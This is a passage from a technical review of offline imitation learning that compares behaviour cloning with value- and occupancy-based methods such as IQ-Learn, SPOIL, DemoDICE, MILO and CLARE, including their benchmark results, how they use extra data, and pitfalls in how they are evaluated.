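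This may be one reason regularisation helped. Weight decay favours smoother policies, which take similar actions in similar states. An overfitted network can reproduce the recorded actions but still act erratically in states between the recorded ones. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how deviations grow.

Li and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to reveal differences between the methods, and they call for tasks with random transitions and more varied initial states. In such tasks, even a learner that made no mistakes would regularly reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, so it would matter more whether learning values helps in unfamiliar states.

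### Complete and thinned trajectories

Earlier studies had reported that cloning performed poorly on the same locomotion tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the earlier studies' thinned trajectories, which left out many of the states along the expert's path.

Suppose an expert takes 500 steps in a deterministic environment with one initial state. Given the complete trajectory, a cloning learner can succeed by copying the recorded action at every step. If the trajectory is thinned to every 20th step, the learner has no recorded action for 475 of the 500 states and has to generalise from the nearest examples. One wrong action can then take it off the expert's path permanently.

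Thinning does much less harm to methods that match occupancy measures while interacting with the environment. If the retained steps are a fair sample, they still show roughly how often the expert visits each region, and the learner can try different actions to find which ones produce similar visits. Cloning may therefore rank near the top with complete trajectories and near the bottom with thinned ones.

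Value-based methods are not always this robust. Li and colleagues compared ValueDICE with Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), another method that matches occupancies, and let both interact with the environment. With one complete trajectory, ValueDICE did well, and its learning curves were similar with and without interaction. With ten trajectories that kept only every 20th step, ValueDICE failed but DAC still worked.

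Li and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem. DAC computes its bootstrapped targets with a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic, and ValueDICE does not. Li and colleagues did not test this by adding a target network to ValueDICE. They also ran the thinned comparison only with interaction, so it does not show how ValueDICE and regularised cloning would rank offline on thinned locomotion data.

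IQ-Learn's offline experiments do use thinned data, and IQ-Learn beat cloning in them. One possible reason is that thinning can give the two methods different amounts of information. If each retained step includes its next state, IQ-Learn uses 50 states in the CartPole example, while cloning uses only the 25 that come with an action. The extra states have no action labels, but they could still influence the features that the network learns. One could test this by also training the cloning network on a task that uses the next states, such as predicting them.

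### SPOIL against cloning and IQ-Learn

Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL in an environment that met the assumptions of their theory. It had 500 states and 1,000 actions, but seven known features were enough to represent the Q-function of every policy. The two experts were a softmax policy with seven parameters and a three-layer neural network trained to behave like it.

SPOIL performed well with both experts. Cloning did much worse with the neural-network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. Moulin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the class.

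Cloning with a seven-parameter softmax policy might have been enough to imitate this expert well, because the neural network was trained to resemble a policy with seven parameters. The result therefore does not show that cloning needs a large policy class here. As shown earlier, the guarantee for linear SPOIL also applies to a cloned policy with the same features and bounded weights. Comparing SPOIL with that policy would show whether SPOIL's advantage came from its objective or from the features.

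Moulin and colleagues also ran a neural version of SPOIL on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. They used the expert data published by Garg and colleagues and thinned it the same way. Averaged over ten seeds, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than both cloning and P²IL, an earlier imitation method.

This result supports the earlier finding that cloning can be beaten on these tasks, though it is not fully independent evidence because the demonstrations and the thinning were the same. It also gives no reason to attribute the improvement over cloning to the use of next states. SPOIL performed similarly to IQ-Learn, even though SPOIL's objective contains only the recorded states and actions, while IQ-Learn's penalty includes the next state.

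### Language models

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) applies inverse soft Q-learning to fine-tuning language models. It rewrites the method's loss as maximum likelihood plus a temporal-difference term, which links the value of each piece of text to the value of the same text with one more token. Setting the term's weight to zero gives ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

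In reported experiments, reward and Q-function methods had clear advantages over maximum likelihood on fixed datasets, without generating new text during training. Mainly, the models kept more variety in their answers while performing well on the task.

Text is a useful test because the next state is always known exactly. But most longer texts occur only once in a fine-tuning dataset. For those texts, a table of values could again satisfy the added term without changing the policy, so the term can only affect the policy through the network's shared weights.

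The penalty on implied rewards may also explain the gain in variety, without any planning ahead. Where the data contain several continuations of the same text, this penalty pushes the learner towards more even probabilities, as in the 90% example. Adding an entropy bonus to maximum likelihood, or raising the sampling temperature, would also increase variety. The temporal-difference term has a distinct advantage only if it gives better answers than these simpler changes at the same level of variety.

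### Which runs were strictly offline?

The published results for one method often mix offline and interactive training. The table separates them for the experiments discussed here.

| Experiment | Expert data | Interaction during training |
|---|---|---|
| ValueDICE and cloning, locomotion | one complete trajectory | no |
| EDM, four control tasks | 1 to 15 trajectories | no |
| EDM, hospital records | recorded treatment decisions | no |
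| IQ-Learn, three control tasks | 1 to 15 thinned trajectories | no |
| IQ-Learn, MuJoCo | 1 or 10 trajectories | yes |
| IQ-Learn, Atari | 20 trajectories | yes |
| ValueDICE and DAC, locomotion | one complete or ten thinned trajectories | yes |
| SPOIL, three control tasks | thinned trajectories | no |
| Inverse Q-learning for language models | fixed fine-tuning data | no |

Running a finished policy to measure its return does not break the strict setting, but choosing hyperparameters by return does, as Smith and colleagues pointed out.

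Garg and colleagues report that a learning rate of 0.0001 worked best for IQ-Learn on tasks with discrete actions, and that the best entropy coefficient was between 0.001 and 0.01, depending on the environment. They do not say whether they judged this by return. Moulin and colleagues compare the best policy that each algorithm found, so they presumably also selected by return.

Selection of this kind favours unstable methods. Suppose two methods each save 20 policies per training run. The first method's policies have an average return of 350 with a standard deviation of 10, and the second method's have an average return of 300 with a standard deviation of 50. If the returns are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 20 will average about 369 for the first method and 393 for the second. The second method scores higher in the comparison, but a user who cannot test the policies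 and picks one at random would get 50 points more on average with the first.

Held-back demonstrations avoid this problem but give a poor estimate of performance when data are scarce. If a learner has 25 state-action pairs and holds back five, its measured accuracy can take only six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Neighbouring states from the same trajectory are also so similar that accuracy on the held-back ones is little evidence of accuracy in new situations. Even a precise estimate of accuracy on the expert's states would miss errors such as the one in the cliff example.

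Another option is to choose the settings on tasks that have a simulator and apply them unchanged to a new task. Jarrett and colleagues did something similar for part of EDM by taking the settings of its sampling procedure from earlier work on energy-based models, with only small modifications. A hospital could realistically do the same, as long as the modifications do not depend on returns in the target environment.

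### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of whether learning values helps would give every method the same demonstrations, including the next states, and the same network. Cloning would get the same choice of regularisers and the same number of tuning attempts as its competitors. All methods would follow the same rule for when to stop training, and that rule would not use returns. If some policies choose actions at random and others always take their preferred action, the test should evaluate both kinds in the same way.

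The test should include both complete and thinned trajectories and report the results separately, since a ranking on one may not hold on the other. It should also vary the initial states and the randomness of the transitions, because cloning is easy when the initial states are similar and the transitions are nearly deterministic.

Researchers could test whether a method's gain over cloning comes from learning the consequences of actions by keeping the method but breaking the link between actions and next states in the data. For IQ-Learn, they could replace the next state in each recorded transition with one drawn at random from the demonstrations. The cloning term and the form of the penalty would stay the same, but the penalty would no longer carry useful information about the environment. If IQ-Learn still beat cloning by as much, the gain could not have come from learning where the expert's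 actions lead.

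## What extra data or assumptions would pin the values down?

In the two-action environment, the demonstrations do not show that $b$ leads from $s_0$ to $u$, or what either action does in $u$. A learner could find this out from records of other policies or by trying the actions itself, or it could ask the expert what to do in $u$. Designers can also normalise the reward, which can fix the level of the values, or restrict the class of Q-functions, which lets a learner generalise from one state to others, but neither assumption shows where an untried action leads.

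### Weighting the records of worse policies

Suppose an older record from a worse policy contains the transition $(s_0,b,u)$. The learner can now connect the value of $b$ in $s_0$ to the value of $u$, but it still needs a reward. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, explain where methods for supplementary data get one. They write many offline methods as a search for the policy that maximises

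$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r(s,a)]-\alpha\,D(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathcal D}),$$

which is the policy's return minus a penalty for departing from the visits in a dataset $\mathcal D$. IQ-Learn is the case in which $r$ is zero everywhere and $\mathcal D$ contains only the expert's data. With supplementary data, whose occupancy is $\mu_S$, the distance to the expert splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_S)-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\mu_E(s,a)}{\mu_S(s,a)}\Big].$$

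Minimising this distance is therefore reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(\mu_E/\mu_S)$ and a penalty for leaving the supplementary data. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can estimate the reward. If the datasets are equally large and the classifier gives a pair a 90% chance of coming from the expert, the ratio is 9 and the reward is $\log 9\approx2.2$, while a 10% chance gives a reward of −2.2.

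Suppose the older records also show that $a$ leads from $u$ to $s_1$ and that $b$ leads back to $u$. Give the expert's pairs a reward of 2.2 and all others −2.2, and ignore the penalty. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of $s_1$ is 22, so

$$Q(u,a)=-2.2+0.9\times22=17.6,\qquad Q(u,b)=-2.2+0.9\times17.6\approx13.6.$$

The demonstrations alone did not rank these two actions, but now $a$ has the higher value because it leads back to the expert's path. The size of the difference is less certain because the finite log-ratio of −2.2 for the other actions comes from the classifier's smoothing. Their true log-ratio is minus infinity, since a deterministic expert never takes them.

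Kim, Seo and colleagues, in *DemoDICE*, developed this idea in 2022. Their method matches the expert's occupancy and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded data as a whole. In the form given by *CEIL* (2023), it maximises

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathcal D}).$$

*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the algorithm in three stages: train a classifier to obtain the reward $r$, fit a V-function, and clone the recorded actions with weights. Solving the objective for the best occupancy shows that the weights are proportional to

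$$\exp\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s)}{1+\alpha}\Big).$$

Fitting $V$ is a convex problem, so DemoDICE avoids the unstable adversarial training of ValueDICE. A recorded action gets a high weight if it resembles the expert's actions or leads to a state with a high value. If the numerator is 0 for one action and −4 for another, the first gets about 55 times the weight of the second with $\alpha=0$, but about 7 times with $\alpha=1$. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the learner closer to the worse policy. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* criticises such constraints as too conservative, especially when the supplementary data are very poor.

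*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) weights the records without learning a reward or running offline reinforcement learning. This is simpler, but a weight based only on resemblance to the expert does not reflect that $a$ leads from $u$ back to $s_1$.

### Relaxing the coverage assumption

Splitting the divergence this way requires the supplementary data to contain every state-action pair the expert visits. If a pair is missing, $\mu_S$ is zero for that pair and its reward is infinite. Sikchi and colleagues add that the ratio is hard to estimate if the datasets are small or barely overlap, and that errors in the classifier can carry over into the policy.

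Their own method, ReCOIL, needs no classifier. It adds supplementary data to both sides of the comparison. With equal shares, it would compare

$$\tfrac12\mu_\pi+\tfrac12\mu_S\quad\text{with}\quad\tfrac12\mu_E+\tfrac12\mu_S.$$

These two mixtures are equal exactly when the learner's occupancy equals the expert's. Suppose a pair that the expert never visits makes up 10% of both the learner's occupancy and the supplementary data. The ratio of $\mu_\pi$ to $\mu_E$ is infinite at that pair, but the ratio of the mixtures is only 2.

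*Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (ICML 2026) also uses a mixture. Its method, ReDICE, keeps the original goal of matching the expert but drops the coverage assumption and the extra penalty that ties the learner to the dataset. The optimisation reduces to a form of regression, which makes training more stable. ReDICE outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and a maritime navigation task, especially with few demonstrations.

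A mixture relaxes the requirement that the worse policies have done everything the expert did. It does not help with state-action pairs missing from both datasets, because there is still no record of which states those actions lead to.

### Fitting a model of the environment

A learner can also use recorded transitions to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then try out policies in the model.

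A dynamics model trained only on demonstrations has the same problem as a Q-function trained on them. No demonstration includes action $b$ in state $s_0$, so the training error does not depend on what the model predicts for that pair. The model will still predict a next state, and a policy could look good in the model because of transitions that do not exist in the real environment.

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, instead fit the model to a large dataset from a worse policy. Their method, MILO, also penalises state-action pairs for which the model is uncertain. It solves

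$$\min_\pi\;\max_f\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{model},\,\pi}\big[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[f(s,a)\big],$$

where $f$ ranges over candidate cost functions with values between 0 and 1, and $b$ is the penalty. With finitely many states, the penalty is

$$b(s,a)=H\min\{\sigma(s,a),\,2\},$$

and the uncertainty $\sigma$ shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the pair occurs in the data. For 50 states, two actions, 100 steps and 95% confidence, a pair with no records gets a penalty of 200. The penalty falls to about 47 with 100 records and 4.6 with 10,000. Since the true cost of a step is at most 1, these theoretical penalties are very cautious. In practice, Chang and colleagues train several networks and use their largest disagreement as the penalty.

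The penalty would not make up for training the model on demonstrations alone. Both actions in $u$ would get the maximum penalty of 200, which would discourage the learner from entering $u$ but give it no basis for choosing between the actions there.

With supplementary data, the imitation gap is at most

$$8H^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\min\{\sigma(s,a),1\}\big]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_E}},$$

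where $\mathcal F$ is the class of cost functions and $n_E$ is the number of expert pairs. The first term averages the uncertainty over the expert's visits only. The supplementary data therefore need to cover what the expert does, but not every possible action. As they grow, this term vanishes and the gap becomes linear in $H$. The guarantee also assumes that the learner's classes contain the true cost function, the true dynamics and the expert's policy.

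Rajaraman and colleagues' lower-bound environment shows why such data help. An older record of the good action in a rare state would show that this action avoids the bad state, even if the demonstrations never include the rare state.

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five MuJoCo tasks with a million transitions from policies that earned between 25% and 66% of the expert's return. Because cloning does well on these tasks with one complete trajectory, they used a small random sample of expert pairs instead, such as 100 pairs for a humanoid robot. MILO came close to the expert on three tasks and beat cloning and ValueDICE on all five. A policy cloned from both datasets together did not match the expert, because cloning copies good and bad actions alike.

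MILO's results depended heavily on the supplementary data. The table shows MILO's return as a share of the expert's, and the column headings give the approximate performance of the policy that collected the data.

| Task | About 50% of expert | About 25% of expert | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (25%, 12% and random) | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
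| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Chang and colleagues treat a lower return as a sign of lower coverage. This is only a rough measure, since two policies with the same return can visit very different states.

### Making the reward conservative

MILO returns a policy. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned model to recover a reward as well. It raises the reward on recorded pairs and lowers it on pairs that the policy visits in the model. If the model's predictions for an expert pair are too uncertain, CLARE redistributes that pair's weight among pairs that the model predicts well, including those from worse policies.

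With expert data alone, this procedure can only shift weight between demonstrated pairs. If the model's predictions are uncertain for 20 of 100 expert pairs, each of the other 80 counts 1.25 times as much. The table shows average returns for datasets of 10,000 transitions. In the mixed datasets, half of the transitions come from the expert.

| Task | CLARE, expert and random | CLARE, expert and medium | CLARE, expert only | Cloning, expert only | IQ-Learn, expert only |
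|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,874 | 3,613 | 4,991 | 1,666 | 2,445 |
| Hopper | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 | 1,436 | 2,854 |
| Ant | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 | 1,798 | 375 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 | 242 | 3,751 |

CLARE did best with expert data only. The mixed datasets contain half as many expert transitions, so the table shows the effect of replacing expert data with worse data rather than adding worse data to it. On Ant and Half-Cheetah, replacing half the expert data with medium-quality data made little difference.

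CLARE also beat cloning on all four tasks when both had only expert data, so this gain cannot come from records of actions the expert did not take. A weak cloning baseline may explain some of the gain. The baseline scored 242 on Half-Cheetah, compared with about 10,750 for the expert, although Li and colleagues had nearly matched their experts on this kind of task with cloning, using one complete trajectory and weight decay.

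The study also tried combining standard inverse reinforcement learning with a model-based offline method. The combination scored no higher than 114 on any task or dataset, so a learned model was not enough on its own. CLARE's results also varied with its uncertainty threshold, which is tuned for each task.

### Conservative Q-learning with a learned reward

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, relies on a penalty without a dynamics model. The method alternates between two updates. It trains a Q-function on the current reward with conservative Q-learning, then moves the reward $R$ towards the implied reward:

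$$R(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;Q(s,a)-\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}.$$

The regression above replaces the reward update Park intended, which was meant to make the expert's actions more likely. That likelihood depends only on the Q-function, which is fixed during the reward update, so its gradient with respect to the reward is zero.

With only a deterministic expert's data and a table of values, this procedure does not identify a reward. For example, action $a$ in $s_1$ leads back to $s_1$. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the initial reward for $a$ is 1, the Q-function can satisfy the Bellman equation with a value of 10 for $a$ and bring the conservative penalty close to zero by lowering the value of $b$. The implied reward is then 1 again. If the initial reward is −1, the value is −10 and the implied reward stays at −1. Park proves that the method converges to a unique solution, but the proof assumes that each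 round of updates brings different reward estimates closer together, which does not happen here.

As in IQ-Learn's offline loss, the low value of $b$ is not evidence that $b$ is bad, and the penalty has no direct effect in $u$.

The algorithm allows a wider dataset that includes the demonstrations. The extra data would show where more actions lead, but the conservative penalty raises the values of all recorded actions, including actions taken by worse policies. Neither update contains a term that favours the expert's actions over the others.

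It is unclear whether the experiments used any data besides expert trajectories. Park mentions D4RL, a collection of benchmark datasets that includes records of weak policies, in the abstract, but specifies only 1 or 10 expert trajectories in the experimental section. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML did better than cloning, DAC and ValueDICE on three of four locomotion tasks. However, Park obtained these scores by training a new policy on the learned reward with soft actor-critic and reported its progress in environment steps. The scores suggest that the reward was useful for learning with interaction, but they do not show how well the method works offline.

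### Running the cloned policy in a simulator

Replay estimation, which Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs a simulator but no rewards or further help from the expert. It addresses a weakness of methods that match how often the expert visits each state. Suppose the expert always takes the same action and lands in one of two states with equal probability. A small set of demonstrations might show one state 60% of the time. A learner that matches this frequency exactly may take a wrong action to visit that state more often.

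Replay estimation uses the simulator to improve the estimate of the expert's visits. It trains a cloned policy on half of the demonstrations and runs it in the simulator. It also estimates how well the learner knows the expert's action in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $w_t$ be the product of these scores from the start of an episode to step $t$. For any function $f_t$ of state and action, the estimate at that step is

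$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}\big[w_t\,f_t(s_t,a_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{held-out demonstrations}}\big[(1-w_t)\,f_t(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The weight is the product of the scores at each step because a simulated trajectory is reliable only if the cloned policy has acted like the expert at every step so far. If the score is 0.9 at each of ten steps, the weight falls to 0.35. The learner then looks for a policy whose visits match the improved estimate.

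Omitting constants and the number of states, the worst-case imitation gap is of order $H^2/N$ for cloning, $H/\sqrt N$ for matching the recorded visits directly, and

$$\min\Big\{\frac{H^{3/2}}{N},\;\frac{H}{\sqrt N}\Big\}$$

for replay estimation. With 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, these are 1, 1 and 0.1. The rates count only the demonstrations, not the simulated episodes, so they do not show how much simulation the method needs. They also do not identify the expert's reward. In unvisited states, the learner can use the simulator to find its way back, as in the earlier example.

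### Asking the expert

DAgger (2011) adds the expert's answers to the training data and retrains the policy. If the learner reaches $u$ and the expert chooses $a$ there, the learner can rank $a$ against $b$. But it can't tell from that choice how much the two actions differ in value, or how good $u$ is compared with other states.

Chang and colleagues point out that such methods can still fail if the expert cannot recover from the learner's mistakes. Suppose a learner makes 0.1 mistakes per episode on average. If the expert could take over after each one and lose only 2 points, the imitation gap would be at most 0.2 points. On the cliff, a mistake loses about 100 points whoever acts afterwards, so the gap could be 10 points.

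The expert's workload depends on the task. Labelling every state in 100 episodes of 100 steps would require 10,000 answers. The learner also has to visit the states before the expert can label them, which may be unacceptable in a hospital.

### Correcting a cloned policy's Q-values on a robot

Dodeja and colleagues' method sets the level of its values from the cloned policy's first rollouts, which can include states the expert never reached. It needs a sparse reward, such as a signal that the task has succeeded, to score these rollouts.

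The initial differences between actions still depend on an assumption, because Dodeja and colleagues set the temperature of the softmax policy to 1. An action with a probability of 99% therefore gets a value 4.6 higher than one with a probability of 1%. If success earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0, no two true values could differ by more than 1. The method can correct such errors because it trains a second copy of the Q-function on the rewards the robot receives. The original copy stays fixed and still evaluates the cloned policy's actions.

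In most simulated tasks, this raised success rates from 50–60% to 80–100%. On a real robot, in tasks such as assembling pipes, success rates after one to two hours of interaction were up to 3.75 times those of the cloned policy.

### Which values each remedy determines

| Remedy | What it needs | Demonstrated pair | Unseen action in a visited state | Unvisited state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio weighting (DemoDICE, ReDICE) | records of other policies | value follows from the classifier's reward | determined if the records include the action | determined if the records include the state and its actions |
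| Dynamics model with a penalty (MILO, CLARE) | records of other policies | value follows from the model and a learned cost or reward | estimated if recorded, otherwise discouraged by assumption | the same, but actions remain unranked if none is recorded |
| BiCQL-ML with expert data only | no extra data for the reward, but interaction to train the tested policies | level can depend on the initial reward | low by assumption | not determined |
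| Replay estimation | a simulator, with no stated limit on episodes | better estimate of how often the expert visits it | learner can observe where it leads | learner can find a way back |
| DAgger | expert answers in states the learner visits | more evidence of the expert's choice, but no level | ranked below the expert's choice | ranked once the expert has answered there |
| Q-values from a cloned policy, corrected online | a reward signal and one to two hours on the robot | level comes from the cloned policy's returns | initially assumed, corrected after the robot tries it | corrected if the robot goes there |
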